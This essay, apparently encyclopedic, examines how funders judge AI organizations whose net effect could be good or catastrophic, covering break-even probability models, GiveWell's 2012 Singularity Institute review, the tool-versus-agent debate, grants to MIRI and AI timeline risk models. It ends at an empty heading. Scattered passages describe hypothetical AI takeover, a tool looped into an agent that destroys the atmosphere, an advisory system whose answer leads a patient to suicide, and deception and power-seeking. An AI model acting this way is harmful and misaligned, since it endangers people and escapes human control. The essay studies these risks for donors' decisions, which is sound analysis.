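# Evaluating AI organizations when their success could be either beneficial or catastrophic

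## What it means for an AI organization's effect to have an uncertain sign

Some AI organizations could do a great deal of good or a great deal of harm, and their funders cannot tell beforehand which it will be. Funders call this sign uncertainty because they don't know whether an organization's total effect will be positive or negative. It is a problem for donors and investors, and for the charity evaluators who advise donors on where a gift does the most good.

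Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, went public in November 2026 at a record valuation of $1.5 trillion. Its seven co-founders have promised to give away 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion at the offering price (Pollard, 2026, *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*). Olson (2026), in *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy*, expects the stock market listings of Anthropic and OpenAI to create the largest charitable organizations in the world. Some of this money will probably go back into AI, because funders close to the industry already pay for work on AI safety. Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, an early Anthropic investor, set up one of these funders, Coefficient Giving, which has directed more than $8 billion to AI safety and other causes since 2014.

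### Sign, size and ordinary failure

Most uncertainty in charity is about how much good a donation will do. A donor to a vaccination programme may not know whether a gift will save 50 lives or 500, but it helps in either case. If the programme fails outright, the only loss is usually the money.

There are exceptions, such as "Scared Straight" programmes, which take young offenders to meet inmates of high-security prisons in the hope of frightening them out of crime. According to *Juvenile delinquency, welfare, justice and therapeutic interventions*, the visits may raise the offenders' risk of reoffending. But this kind of failure is limited in scale, and researchers can discover it by counting who reoffends.

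Much of the possible harm from AI comes from developers succeeding. A developer that runs out of money before it builds anything powerful leaves the world roughly as it was, while one that succeeds may produce systems that cure diseases or systems that nobody can control.

In a 2025 interview, 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, Karnofsky said that in global health nearly everyone wants fewer children to die of preventable diseases, but that whatever a group is trying to do in AI, some coalition is trying to do the opposite. Karnofsky co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell and the funder now called Coefficient Giving. He now works at Anthropic and has a large financial stake in it through his wife, the company's president.

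Karnofsky thought a second reason was more important, and it applies well beyond AI. The further into the future a donor looks, the harder it is to know whether an action does more good than harm. Even malaria nets have close to a 50/50 chance of being good or bad if the donor judges them by their effect on all future generations. Sign uncertainty therefore depends partly on which effects the donor counts. It matters a lot in AI funding because many donors to AI safety care about those distant effects.

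### The organizations concerned

The clearest cases are developers such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, which build frontier models (the most capable AI systems of their day). 80,000 Hours' careers guide *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023) describes how a responsible developer could help by studying dangers on models that outsiders cannot access, warning the public about what it finds, and adopting safety rules that rivals then copy. The guide's example is the "responsible scaling policy" that Anthropic published in 2023, which seems to have led OpenAI and Google DeepMind to write similar frameworks. But most jobs at a developer help the company succeed and so bring powerful AI closer, which leaves everyone less time to make it safe. The company might also build the system that causes a catastrophe. The benefits and harms are hard to separate because a developer needs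 to stay at or near the frontier to do most of this good.

Safety groups try to reduce the danger by working on alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend), testing models, or advising governments, but their work can backfire. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgments of its answers, began as alignment research. It made models easier to control, but it arguably also sped up the whole field by making models more useful. When safety work advances general AI ability as a side effect, researchers call it a capabilities externality.

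Karnofsky also said in the 80,000 Hours interview that a promising alignment method might do harm by drawing people away from another one that would have worked, or by giving them a false sense of security. *Quotes*, a collection of remarks on how safety work can backfire, includes an argument by Wei Dai, a writer on AI risk. Dai argues that company leaders will hold back an AI system while it has problems they can see and understand. Solving those problems therefore brings the release forward and leaves less time to solve obscure ones that leaders would overlook. If Dai is right, some competent and successful safety research has negative expected value.

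This worry is not new. In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, Critch and Krueger (2020) examined 29 research directions that might help humanity survive advanced AI and discussed the possible side effects of each. They wrote that the result would have been "a very empty document" if they had included only directions with no potential for bad side effects.

Capability-adjacent groups are the third kind. They do not mainly build frontier models, but their research, tests, data or trainees may help those who do. Epoch AI, a nonprofit that studies trends in AI, is one example. Its *What is Epoch?* (2025) acknowledges that many of its projects may advance AI, and says the organization is neutral on whether such advances will benefit society. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI commissioned it to write 300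 advanced mathematics problems. A hard test like this shows the public how capable models have become, but it can also give a developer a target to improve against.

People move between the two sides as well. One Epoch co-founder left to start Apollo Research, which works on AI safety. Another left with three colleagues to start Mechanize, which makes data for automating human work. Training programmes face a similar problem. *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis*, a survey of people who had trained in safety research at MATS, found three who described their current work as AI capabilities. Two of them worked at Anthropic on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model.

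Donors concerned about AI risk still fund such groups. Epoch AI's *Our funding* lists about $48 million from Coefficient Giving since June 2022, nearly half of it from a single grant in October 2026.

### Expected value and the counterfactual

To find the expected value of an action, one multiplies the value of each possible result by its probability and adds up the products. *How should risk and ambiguity affect our charitable giving?* uses the example of a trip to the beach, worth 2 in cold weather, 3 in warm weather and 6 in hot. Suppose the chance of cold is one half, and the chances of warm and hot are one quarter each. The trip then has an expected value of 1 + 0.75 + 1.5 = 3.25, and it is the better choice if staying at home is worth less than that. (Other decision rules give extra weight to the bad results.)

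The value of a grant also has to be measured against the counterfactual, which is what would have happened without the grant, the investment or the organization. If a laboratory would have raised the same million dollars elsewhere, a donor's million changes little, whether the laboratory does good or harm.

A grant's effect can have a different sign from the effect of the organization that receives it. 80,000 Hours argues that a person can do work that reduces risk at a company that makes the world more dangerous overall. Similarly, a grant that pays only for a developer's safety team might be good even if the developer is not, provided that the developer would not have paid for the team anyway and does not use the savings to move faster.

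### A model with two outcomes

Suppose that an organization's work ends in one of two ways. With probability *p* it produces a benefit of size *B*, and with probability 1 − *p* it produces a harm of size *C*. Its expected value is

*pB* − (1 − *p*)*C*

This equals zero when *pB* = (1 − *p*)*C*, which rearranges to

*p* = *C* / (*B* + *C*)

This is the break-even probability. Funding the organization has positive expected value if *p* is above it and negative expected value if *p* is below it. Here, *p* is the chance that the organization's effect on the world is good, not the chance that it succeeds at its own project.

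Doctors have used the same formula for decades. *The threshold model revisited* recounts how Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer asked how probable a disease must be before treating the patient is as good as not treating. *Dual Processing Model for Medical Decision-Making* gives the answer as 1 / (1 + *B*/*H*), where *B* is the net benefit of treating a sick patient and *H* is the net harm of treating a healthy one. This equals *H* / (*B* + *H*), the break-even probability again. According to *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine*, clinicians may treat malaria even when it is not very probable, because delay can kill, but they want to be nearly certain of cancer before they start chemotherapy. A donor who thinks that an AI organization could do far more harm than good is in the position of the clinician considering chemotherapy, but has no medical literature to supply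 the values of *B* and *H*.

Suppose an AI organization would produce a benefit of 1 if its effect is good and a harm of 4 if its effect is bad (the numbers are only illustrative). The break-even probability of a good effect is then 0.8. A donor who puts the probability at 0.85 calculates an expected value of 0.85 × 1 − 0.15 × 4 = +0.25, while a donor who puts it at 0.75 calculates 0.75 × 1 − 0.25 × 4 = −0.25. A difference of ten percentage points is small for something so hard to predict, yet it means the first donor should fund the organization and the second should be willing to pay to stop it. If the same donors considered an ordinary charity with the same benefit, where failure only wastes money worth 0.05, their expected values would be about 0.84 and 0.74, and they would agree that it is worth funding.

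Estimates from people in the field are much closer to even than 0.85. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Karnofsky for 80,000 Hours, suggested that some safety research is now about 60% likely to help and 40% likely to hurt, judged over the next few decades. Karnofsky put the odds for the very long run at slightly favourable, but worse than 51/49. In the two-outcome model, 60/40 odds justify funding only if the possible harm is less than 1.5 times the possible benefit, and at 51/49 the limit falls to about 1.04 times. If harm and benefit are equal, going from 60/40 to 51/49 cuts the expected value from 0.2 to 0.02. Karnofsky still thinks AI is probably the most important cause to work on because the stakes are so high, but not by orders of magnitude.

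Wiblin added that by far the most likely result of most safety work is no effect at all. With a 95% chance of no effect, the two donors' figures shrink to +0.0125 and −0.0125, but the break-even probability is still 0.8. The grant's cost now matters more. If the same money could do 0.02 of good elsewhere, the first donor should now send it there.

The model is crude because *B* and *C* each average a wide range of outcomes and nobody can measure *p*. Some philosophers go further and argue that the considerations for and against may be impossible to weigh, a condition they call complex cluelessness.

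### Why a stronger organization is not always a better one

Suppose a large grant doubles the scale of an organization's work, and with it both the possible benefit and the possible harm. The first donor's +0.25 becomes +0.5 and the second donor's −0.25 becomes −0.5, but the break-even probability stays the same. More talented staff or better management would have the same effect.

The 80,000 Hours careers guide applies this logic to the common excuse that if you don't take a harmful job, someone else will. A company that offers someone a job probably expects them to do it better than the next candidate would, and doing a harmful job better causes more harm.

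Much of what evaluators look for in a charity, such as a capable team and a record of meeting its targets, is evidence about the size of its effect but only weak evidence about the sign. It is some evidence about sign because capable people may be better at noticing when a project is about to backfire. Funding many different projects is safer than funding one. When Wiblin proposed doubling every kind of safety work together, Karnofsky agreed that the odds would be better than 51/49, because the errors of separate projects partly cancel. They will not cancel if all the projects rest on the same mistaken belief.

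Investors have even less practice with the problem. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who invests in AI companies and donates to AI safety, has said that people very rarely worry about a startup being net negative, and that he could not remember a case outside AI, though he might be forgetting some. He believes venture capitalists and Silicon Valley technologists tend to dismiss the idea that AI threatens human survival mainly because their assumption that startups do good is too strong for them to treat AI as an exception. He also thinks that admitting uncertainty about the sign makes it harder to raise money. He recalled an event in San Francisco where heads of leading technology companies spoke of wanting to create many externalities (effects on third parties), as if these could only be positive.

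This is one investor's impression, and companies outside AI have certainly done harm. But it helps explain how investors approach AI companies. If the sign is nearly always positive, an investor only needs to ask whether a company will succeed and how big it will become, and someone who has spent a career asking those two questions will tend to ask them about an AI company too.

### Four parts of the total effect

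A single value of *p* lumps several disagreements together. It helps to divide an organization's total effect into four parts, each of which can be positive or negative:

- **Value given success.** This is what the world gains or loses if the organization achieves its goal. Even alignment is open to doubt here, since a method that makes AI systems obedient could help a small group of people seize power.
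- **Time moved.** The organization may bring advanced AI forward or delay it. Earlier is not always worse. 80,000 Hours notes that if computing power keeps growing during a delay, progress afterwards could be faster and more dangerous.
- **Influence gained.** A funder or a safety group may win a say in what a developer or a government does. It may use that say badly, or create powers that pass to someone else.
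- **Effects on other actors.** Rivals may copy an organization's safety rules or race to catch up with it. Karnofsky's example is more mundane: a good safety researcher who annoys the wrong person may do more harm than the research does good.

The parts of an organization's effect are connected. A developer, for instance, has influence partly because its models are at the frontier, and keeping them there also changes how soon advanced AI arrives. An evaluator can be fairly sure of most of the parts and still not know the sign of the total. If success is worth +3, influence +1, the effects on other actors −1, and the change in timing between −2 and −4, the total is between +1 and −1.

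## When reaching the organization's goal may be the harm: GiveWell and the Singularity Institute

Charity evaluators spend most of their effort judging whether an organization can reach its goal. They rarely ask whether reaching it would be good, because almost nobody doubts the value of a goal like reducing malaria deaths. An evaluator of an AI organization has to ask both questions.

Let *s* be the probability that the organization reaches its goal, *V* the value of its doing so, and *F* the value of its failing, each compared with the counterfactual. The organization's expected value is then

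*sV* + (1 − *s*)*F*

If failure leaves the world roughly as it was, *F* is close to zero, and the total has the same sign as *V*, the value if the organization succeeds. Competence raises the probability of success, *s*, which increases the expected benefit if *V* is positive and the expected harm if *V* is negative. A donor therefore needs a separate argument about whether *V* is positive.

Karnofsky made such an argument in 2012, when he explained why GiveWell would not recommend the Singularity Institute, a small charity that began in 2000 and renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. Its staff feared that the first AI far more intelligent than humans would wipe out humanity unless someone had designed its goals very carefully. They hoped to work out the theory for building a "Friendly" AI, meaning one whose goals fit what humans want.

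GiveWell's followers had already been asking about the Institute. In GiveWell's *Singularity Summit* (2010), Karnofsky wrote that AI carried enormous risks and upsides but that he did not think the Institute was a strong opportunity for donors. In the comments, one reader asked what would happen if a charity trying to reduce the risk of extinction ended up causing the end of life. Another replied that a donor doesn't need to be confident in the charity, only to believe that it lowers the risk on average. That is correct, but the donor still needs some reason to expect the charity to lower the risk rather than raise it.

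### Defusing a bomb

In May 2011 Karnofsky discussed the Institute by phone with Tallinn, who supported it, and Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic. *Phone conversation, 5/10/11* (Karnofsky and Tallinn, 2011) contains an edited transcript of the call and the emails that followed.

Tallinn put the probability of humanity dying in an AI disaster in double digits. He compared himself to someone with a terminal disease, for whom doing nothing is much worse than trying a cure too early. He also compared the work to trying to defuse a bomb.

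Amodei thought this image assumed too much understanding of the situation. There might be no bomb, or it might look very different from what they expected, and the actions they thought would defuse it might be the ones most likely to set it off. Karnofsky was willing to suppose there was a bomb, but said that none of them knew anything about bombs and that a bomb squad might or might not be on its way. He argued that people who understand so little cannot help the squad by thinking up ideas for it and should direct their energy elsewhere.

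Karnofsky's doubt is about *s*, because he expected the work to be useless, while Amodei's remark about setting off the bomb is about *V*. Tallinn answered that intelligence is obviously explosive, given what humans have done to the planet, and that the burden of proof therefore falls on anyone who says the Institute's work cannot be useful. This is a reasonable answer to Karnofsky, since useless work wastes only money and effort. It doesn't answer Amodei, because if the work itself might set off the bomb, a bigger bomb is a reason for more care as well as more effort.

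### Why a "Friendly" AI might still be a disaster

Karnofsky published his full evaluation in May 2012 on LessWrong, a forum where many of the Institute's supporters wrote. GiveWell supported the decision not to recommend the Institute, but Karnofsky (2012) took sole responsibility for the arguments. He showed a draft to several people, including Amodei and Luke Muehlhauser, the Institute's executive director.

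Karnofsky began by assuming that the Institute succeeds completely by its own standards. In his scenario, it creates an AI vastly more intelligent than any human, has a formal argument that the AI's goal is Friendly, gets 100 of the world's most intelligent and experienced people to check the argument, and then switches the AI on. He estimated a greater than 90% chance that the outcome would be about as bad as one caused by an unfriendly AI.

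Karnofsky admitted that he had no tight argument for this number. He quoted Wei Dai's observation that cryptographers often prove a system secure and later find that the proof was wrong or used the wrong definition of security. Karnofsky added that the designers might correctly program values that turn out to be catastrophic, or that the AI might have a flawed picture of the world, with the flaw showing only after the AI had made large changes to its surroundings. He based these concerns on his belief that complex plans usually fail when nobody can test and correct them along the way.

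A 10% chance of a good outcome makes building such an AI better than nobody building one only if the benefit is more than nine times the harm.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, the Institute's best-known researcher, challenged the 90% figure. He asked how Karnofsky could know in advance that all those careful people would miss something. He argued that the complexity of human values and the number of subtle traps are both finite. He also denied that the Institute saw proof as a guarantee of safety. He thought an AI might work if its designers had proved that it would keep its goals while rewriting itself, but that one built without any proofs would certainly end in disaster.

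Muehlhauser agreed that Friendly AI was very hard, but argued that if someone is going to build a superintelligent AI anyway, the alternative to a Friendly design is a careless one, which he thought would almost certainly be fatal. Cutting the chance of disaster from nearly 100% to 90% would then be a great achievement. This reply works against the 90% figure taken alone, and Karnofsky had already conceded that so far he had shown only that Friendliness theory could reduce the danger by a limited amount. To conclude that the Institute might increase the danger, he needed to show that it was drawing people away from a safer alternative.

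### Tools and agents

Karnofsky's alternative was "tool AI", and his example was Google Maps. The program scores possible routes and displays the best one, and the user decides whether to follow it. An agent would do the same calculation and then act on the result. Karnofsky argued that programmers can leave out the action wherever they can separate it from the calculation. He believed that practically all existing software could run as a tool, so people should expect very advanced AI to take that form too. The Institute assumed that such AI would be an agent, and hoped to build one.

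Tallinn had already questioned this in the 2011 emails, pointing out that anyone could connect a trivial "master" program to such a tool. The program might, for example, repeatedly query the tool for which data to send over the internet to remove the oxygen from the atmosphere, and then send that data. He also expected competing groups to feel strong pressure to cut the time their systems spent waiting for a human. Karnofsky agreed that the tool would be enormously dangerous, mainly because its owner could use it to take over the world. But he thought a greedy or malicious owner would ignore research on Friendliness, and that even such an owner would be afraid to let the system act by itself.

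Near the end of the exchange, Tallinn summarized the position he thought Karnofsky was defending, which was that there is at least a 99% chance that the first very advanced AI will be a tool, that it will have no harmful side effects, and that nobody will use it to create another kind of AI. Tallinn gave this combination less than 10% simply because it had so many parts, and probably less than 1% given other evidence. Karnofsky said the summary wasn't exactly his position but might be close enough. He thought they disagreed less about computer science than about how people would use AI and how to act under uncertainty.

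Yudkowsky replied in 2012 that tools have hidden dangers of their own. A very capable system might recommend a DNA sequence as a cure for cancer, and no human could check whether the resulting protein would work. Users would have to take the advice on faith, and it could also change what they did. In an example he borrowed from another commenter, a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The system answers that death is certain and close, and the patient commits suicide, which gets rid of the disease at no cost and makes the prediction accurate.

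Yudkowsky also denied that tools were the normal form of software. Cars adjust their fuel mixture without asking the driver, and trading programs buy and sell shares too quickly for a person to approve each order. He thought designing a safe tool would take almost the same skills as designing a safe agent, so the Institute's work would be useful either way.

### From the premises to the sign

Karnofsky concluded that the Institute's work, if it affected the risk of human extinction at all, would increase that risk. The strength of this inference depends on whose plans the Institute changes.

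Suppose a careless agent always leads to catastrophe, a Friendly agent does so 90% of the time, and a tool 30% of the time. (The 90% is Karnofsky's lower bound and the other figures are only illustrative.) If the Institute persuades the developer who will succeed first to switch from a careless agent to a Friendly one, the chance of catastrophe falls by 10 percentage points. A switch from a tool to a Friendly agent raises it by 60 points. The Institute then reduces the overall risk only if it is more than six times as likely to persuade the builder of a careless agent as the builder of a tool. But if Friendly agents lead to catastrophe only half the time, the first switch lowers the chance by 50 points and the second raises it by 20, so the Institute can reduce the risk even if it is twice as likely to persuade the builder of a tool.

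Karnofsky thought the Institute was much more likely to have no effect. He saw an over 90% chance that its distinction between Friendly and unfriendly goals would turn out to be irrelevant or meaningless, partly because less advanced AI tools might transform the world first and make any earlier theory obsolete. In the 2011 call, he had compared some of the Institute's work to designing Facebook before the internet was in use.

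Muehlhauser and Yudkowsky answered that Karnofsky had viewed the Institute's mission too narrowly. The Institute wanted to gather experts on the whole problem of AI risk, and those experts would judge which designs were safe and might well recommend tools. Karnofsky accepted that his objections were weaker against such a broad mission, but said that donors should then demand a more impressive organization because they would have less to check it against. A broad goal also makes *V* less informative. Reducing the risk from AI is good by definition, so a donor has to ask whether the group can tell which actions would reduce it.

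### A badly run organization with a dangerous goal

Much of the evaluation is about competence. Karnofsky complained that the Institute argued its case poorly, had few impressive endorsements, and had passed up chances to test its abilities on something outsiders could judge. It also lost $118,803 to theft in 2009, 22% of that year's budget.

All of this lowers *s*, which is a reason to give the money to someone else if *V* is positive but is reassuring if *V* is negative. Karnofsky could consistently use both criticisms against donating, since money given to a weak group is wasted even if its goal is good, and money given to a strong group does harm if its goal is bad. But the criticisms conflict over whether a donor should want the organization to improve. Muehlhauser accepted many of the complaints about management and described reforms, including tighter financial controls, which Karnofsky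 welcomed. On Karnofsky's own premises, though, a better-run Institute would be more dangerous unless it also changed its approach. He partly allowed for this by saying he was unlikely to think well of its work until it answered his objections or changed its positions.

### "Even a chance" of saving the world

Supporters often told Karnofsky that the Institute's goal was so important that even a tiny chance of success justified a donation. He called this a form of Pascal's Mugging, a thought experiment in which a stranger demands money and promises a reward so large that paying seems worthwhile however unlikely the stranger is to deliver it.

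Karnofsky had explained in the comments at GiveWell that he objected to investing when he had no idea of the probability except that it seemed very low. He would pay to avert a one-in-a-billion chance of a billion early deaths if he trusted the figure. Nick Beckstead, who later worked with him at Open Philanthropy, replied that people can be confident a probability is above some minimum without knowing exactly what it is. He also noted that voting isn't irrational even though a vote in some swing states has roughly a 1 in 10 million chance of deciding a US presidential election. Karnofsky said he couldn't comfortably put the Institute's chance of success above any minimum. Muehlhauser denied that the Institute relied on the small-probability argument at all, because he thought its chance of having a large effect was not tiny.

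A donor who counts a one-in-a-billion chance that the Institute saves humanity must also count the chance that it helps destroy humanity. If the chance of destruction is two in a billion and the harm would be as large as the benefit, raising the stakes makes the donation worse.

### Withholding money to help the mission

Karnofsky declined to recommend the Institute and argued that people who accepted his arguments would probably serve its mission better by withholding money than by donating. Losing support might push the Institute to improve, or free money for other approaches. He suggested putting the money into a donor-advised fund (an account from which the donor later recommends grants to charities) and announcing that it would go to groups working on existential risks, such as human extinction. He didn't want to take this argument to the extreme, and thought the case for the Institute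 having some money was stronger than the case for it having as much as it did.

Muehlhauser replied that reforming the Institute would be easier than replacing it, because it had already attracted donors and staff and had learned how to run an unusual kind of organization. Improvements also cost money. One commenter asked Karnofsky what sort of group would meet his standards, and how likely such a group was to appear within five or ten years if donors moved their money into these funds. This is the right counterfactual to ask about, because if no better group appears and the Institute can't afford to improve, withholding money helps only if the Institute's work was harmful.

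### Tools and agents since 2012

Karnofsky's forecast looked good for a while, because the chatbots that made AI popular mostly answered questions and left people to act on the answers. In *Can we evaluate the tool versus agent AGI prediction*, a 2023 discussion, one commenter credited him with partly foreseeing this so early, but thought a rival prediction by the writer Gwern was proving more accurate. Gwern had argued that tools would be less intelligent and less economically valuable than agents, and companies were already turning their models into agents as fast as they could. AI agents that write software and operate other programs with little supervision are now in wide use.

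The usual method is close to Tallinn's master program. A simple loop prompts a model for the next action, carries it out, feeds the result back to the model and repeats. Karnofsky knew in 2011 that people could do this, but he was wrong about whether they would want to. He had written that connecting Google Maps to a car was "neither easy nor tempting to any reasonable person".

By 2016 he had also become less confident in tools for technical reasons, which he explained in Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*. Reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding it for good results, may make it much easier to build an effective agent than an effective tool. His case for tools had also relied on users being able to see how a system reaches its answers, which modern machine learning makes extremely hard. He also had not seen any AI researchers use the distinction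 between tools and agents to dismiss the risk.

The Institute's picture of an agent also has problems. Its researchers often described a machine that pursues an explicit goal far too literally, such as one that floods a room to make sure a cauldron is full. A commenter in the 2023 discussion argued that a robot running on a language model would simply fill the cauldron, because these models show considerable common sense about what people mean. He added that worries about deception and power-seeking remained.

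This weakens the claim that the Institute made things worse. Karnofsky's charge depended on the Institute drawing people away from building tools. If profit and competition push developers towards agents anyway, there were few tool builders to draw away. The charge that the Institute's theory would prove irrelevant is harder to dismiss, because companies did not build their agents around the kind of explicit goals the theory described.

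### The grants to MIRI

Karnofsky's views on AI risk had changed considerably by the time Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) began to fund the Institute. In 2012 he had assumed that experts ignored the risk because they had strong counterarguments. Karnofsky (2016), in *Three Key Issues I’ve Changed My Mind About*, concluded that no academic field had the relevant expertise. He had met more AI researchers and found that many were uninterested in the problem but had no concrete reasons to dismiss it.

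In 2016 Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000, which MIRI (2016) announced as its largest grant to date. Before deciding, Open Philanthropy examined five of the recent results MIRI considered its best, with help from eight outside academics and four technical advisers, including Amodei. A programme officer also spent about 100 hours trying to understand the research agenda. Open Philanthropy judged the total output comparable to what an intelligent graduate student might produce without supervision in one to three years. The advisers agreed that the work was especially unlikely to help if transformative AI arrived within 20 years through deep learning, the approach behind today's models.

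Because of these reservations, Open Philanthropy decided against a grant of $1.5 million a year, which would have let MIRI hire four to six more researchers. It still gave MIRI some money because it was unsure of its assessment, wanted a variety of approaches in the field, and credited MIRI with describing the alignment problem early and in detail. It also warned that MIRI's undiplomatic communication had often made mainstream researchers more dismissive of the problem and might do so again.

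That is a worry about whether the work would do good or harm, but a much milder one than in 2012. Open Philanthropy mainly asked how relevant the research was and how much progress MIRI had made. In its published reasoning, it didn't discuss whether successful research might increase the risk of catastrophe.

In 2017 Open Philanthropy gave MIRI another $3.75 million over three years, intended to cover about half its budget. An outstanding machine learning researcher had written a very positive review of MIRI's work on "logical induction", a way of assigning probabilities to mathematical statements that have not yet been proved or disproved. Open Philanthropy was also less worried that a large grant would look like a strong endorsement, because it had by then funded several other groups in the field, including OpenAI. Its advisers' opinions, on balance, still left it sceptical that the research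 was valuable, but it now saw a stronger case that the work had "a nontrivial chance of turning out to be extremely valuable". In 2019 it gave MIRI a further $2,652,500 over two years, according to its *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2019).

The reasoning in 2017 resembles the "even a chance" argument that Karnofsky had rejected, although Open Philanthropy now had an expert's review to support the probability. The reasoning also works only if the research is less likely to cause a large harm than an equally large benefit.

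## Whether earlier advanced AI raises or lowers total risk

One of the main worries about funding AI organizations is that they speed up the arrival of advanced AI. A donor first needs to know how good or bad it would be for advanced AI to arrive a year earlier. How much any one organization can change the date is a separate question.

Developing advanced AI earlier leaves less time for safety work. But safe and very capable AI might protect humanity from engineered pandemics, nuclear war and other dangers. If so, getting it a year sooner would mean one less year of exposure to them.

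### The 2015 model

In 2015 a researcher at Open Philanthropy compared these two effects in a GiveWell blog post, *Differential technological development*. The comparison used numbers from a survey at a 2008 conference on global catastrophic risks, organized by Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute. The median participant put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 19%, including 5 percentage points from advanced AI.

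The model spreads the other 14 percentage points of risk evenly over the 85 years from 2015 to 2100 and assumes that this risk becomes negligible once safe AI exists. Each year of speed-up therefore removes 14/85, or about 0.16 points, of other risk. To cancel this, the risk from AI would have to rise from 5% to about 5.16%, a relative increase of about 3.3%. Speed-up makes extinction more likely if losing a year of preparation raises AI risk by more than this, and less likely if the increase is smaller.

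The same reasoning works for any estimates. Let *A* be the risk from AI, *O* the risk from everything else and *X* the number of years of speed-up. The speed-up removes *OX*/85 of other risk. If it also raises AI risk by a fraction *f* of itself, it adds *fA*. The two are equal when

*f* = *X* / (85 × *A*/*O*)

The break-even increase in AI risk therefore depends on the ratio of AI risk to other risk. At a ratio of 0.1, speeding up AI by a year is harmful only if it raises AI risk by more than 11.8% of its original level. At a ratio of 10, the threshold is 0.12%.

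Two donors can agree that losing a year of preparation raises AI risk by a relative 2%, yet disagree about whether speeding up AI raises or lowers total risk. If the first thinks that AI poses a 1% risk and everything else 10%, getting advanced AI a year earlier removes 0.12 percentage points of risk and adds 0.02. If the second thinks that AI poses a 10% risk and everything else 1%, the same speed-up removes 0.01 points and adds 0.2.

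The researcher found no simple and reasonable way to model *f*, so did not estimate it, but gave an example. If halving AI risk from 5% to 2.5% would take 20 more years of research, each year would lower the risk by an average of 0.125 percentage points. This is less than 0.16, so speed-up would make humanity slightly safer. But if 15 years were enough, each year would lower the risk by 0.167 points, and speed-up would be slightly harmful.

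The average may also be misleading, because a speed-up removes the last year before AI arrives. That year is worth less than the average if researchers solve the easy problems first, and more if they make most of their progress once they can study something close to the finished system.

The researcher concluded that the net effect was unclear and had little confidence in the survey. The 5% estimate presumably already included some guess about when AI would arrive and how prepared people would be. Safe AI might reduce the risk from nuclear weapons less than the risk from biological ones. The model also leaves out every catastrophe short of extinction.

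Brian Tomasik, who writes about reducing suffering, replied in the comments that his own ratio was close to 10, so speeding up AI was still a bad idea under the model. He added that less general AI might help small groups cause destruction before any superhuman system could prevent it. He also thought that people who care much more about reducing suffering than about creating happiness should oppose speeding up AI even if it makes extinction less likely. His reason was that advanced AI would probably colonize space and might spread suffering there, while other causes of extinction would leave space empty.

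### Risks that grow with time and risks that come with an invention

Spreading the other 14 points evenly treats them all as what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls state risks, such as an asteroid strike, which build up for as long as the world stays vulnerable. A step risk, by contrast, comes with a particular event, such as the invention of a dangerous technology, and doesn't grow with a longer wait before the event.

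Bringing advanced AI forward reduces state risks by shortening the time we are exposed to them, but it reduces the step risk from another technology only if it makes AI arrive before that technology instead of after it. GiveWell's post gives the example of atomically precise manufacturing, which would build objects atom by atom. If that technology is due in 2060 and advanced AI in 2050, bringing AI forward to 2049 doesn't reduce the step risk, because AI would arrive first either way. If AI were due just after it, bringing AI forward by a year could make a great difference, because AI could then arrive first.

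McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, estimated the two kinds of risk separately. He guessed that a superintelligent AI built in 2022 would have had a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that each year of alignment research lowers this by about one percentage point. For the other dangers, he used estimates from *The Precipice*, by the philosopher Toby Ord. State risks such as nuclear war, climate change and asteroids add up to about 0.003 percentage points a year, roughly 1/300 of the risk that a year of alignment research removes. If these were the only other risks, humanity could wait centuries to build superintelligent AI with little added risk.

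Step risks from other technologies, mainly engineered pandemics and unforeseen inventions, total about 8% this century, or only 0.08 percentage points a year if spread evenly. McAleese thought an extra year of delay would probably reduce total risk, but a delay of hundreds of years would not. His conclusion depends heavily on the figure of one point a year, which he called very uncertain.

Rushing AI so that it arrives before other dangerous technologies leaves less time for alignment research. Bostrom's alternative is differential technological development, which means slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones. Slowing down work on dangerous pathogens, for instance, lets AI arrive first without reducing the time for alignment research. Speeding up vaccines or AI safety research also helps. The strategy may require more international coordination than is realistic,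 but donors can apply it on a small scale by asking whether a grant helps protective work more than it helps dangerous work.

### Moving all progress forward

The 2015 model moves AI to an earlier date but keeps the arrival dates of all other technologies the same. But AI is a research tool, so faster AI may bring other inventions forward too. If AI and engineered pathogens both arrive a year sooner, earlier AI doesn't cut a year from the time the world spends facing engineered pathogens, and much of the 0.16-point benefit disappears.

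In *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, Ord represents the future as a curve that shows how good things are at each moment, and its total value as the area under the curve. In Forethought's *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024), he considers the extreme case and asks what happens if science, technology, institutions and morals all jump ahead together by one year.

If humanity has a fixed end date, such as the death of the sun, a one-year jump in progress skips a year at today's quality of life and adds a year at the final quality, which may be much higher. But progress may itself cause the end, for example through a weapon that leads to extinction soon after its invention. The end would then also come a year sooner, so humanity would lose a year at today's quality without gaining one later.

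If the final year is *k* times as good as the present one, the jump is worth *k* − 1 with a fixed end and −1 with an end that progress brings about. If the second kind of end has probability *e*, the expected value is (1 − *e*)*k* − 1, which is positive only if *e* is below 1 − 1/*k*. The jump is therefore justified if the final year is twice as good as today's and *e* is below 50%, or if it is ten times as good and *e* is below 90%. Ord argues that historians and economists who praise progress rarely ask which kind of end is more likely, although the answer affects whether the jump's value is positive or negative. He doesn't answer the question himself.

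A commenter on *Responses to Toby Ord's critique of progress studies* pointed to Leopold Aschenbrenner and Philip Trammell's work modeling growth and existential risk. Aschenbrenner has argued that humanity may be in a dangerous period in which it can build doomsday technologies but is not yet rich enough to spend heavily on safety. Faster growth could shorten this period and improve the odds of survival, even if it raises the risk at first. On this argument, whether faster growth lowers total risk depends on whether people would spend their extra wealth on safety in time.

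Ord's argument does not count against speeding up particular technologies. But he notes that if advancing everything is bad and advancing some parts is good, advancing the rest must be even worse than advancing everything. AI could belong to either group, since it might cause humanity's end or prevent it.

### What people could do with an extra year

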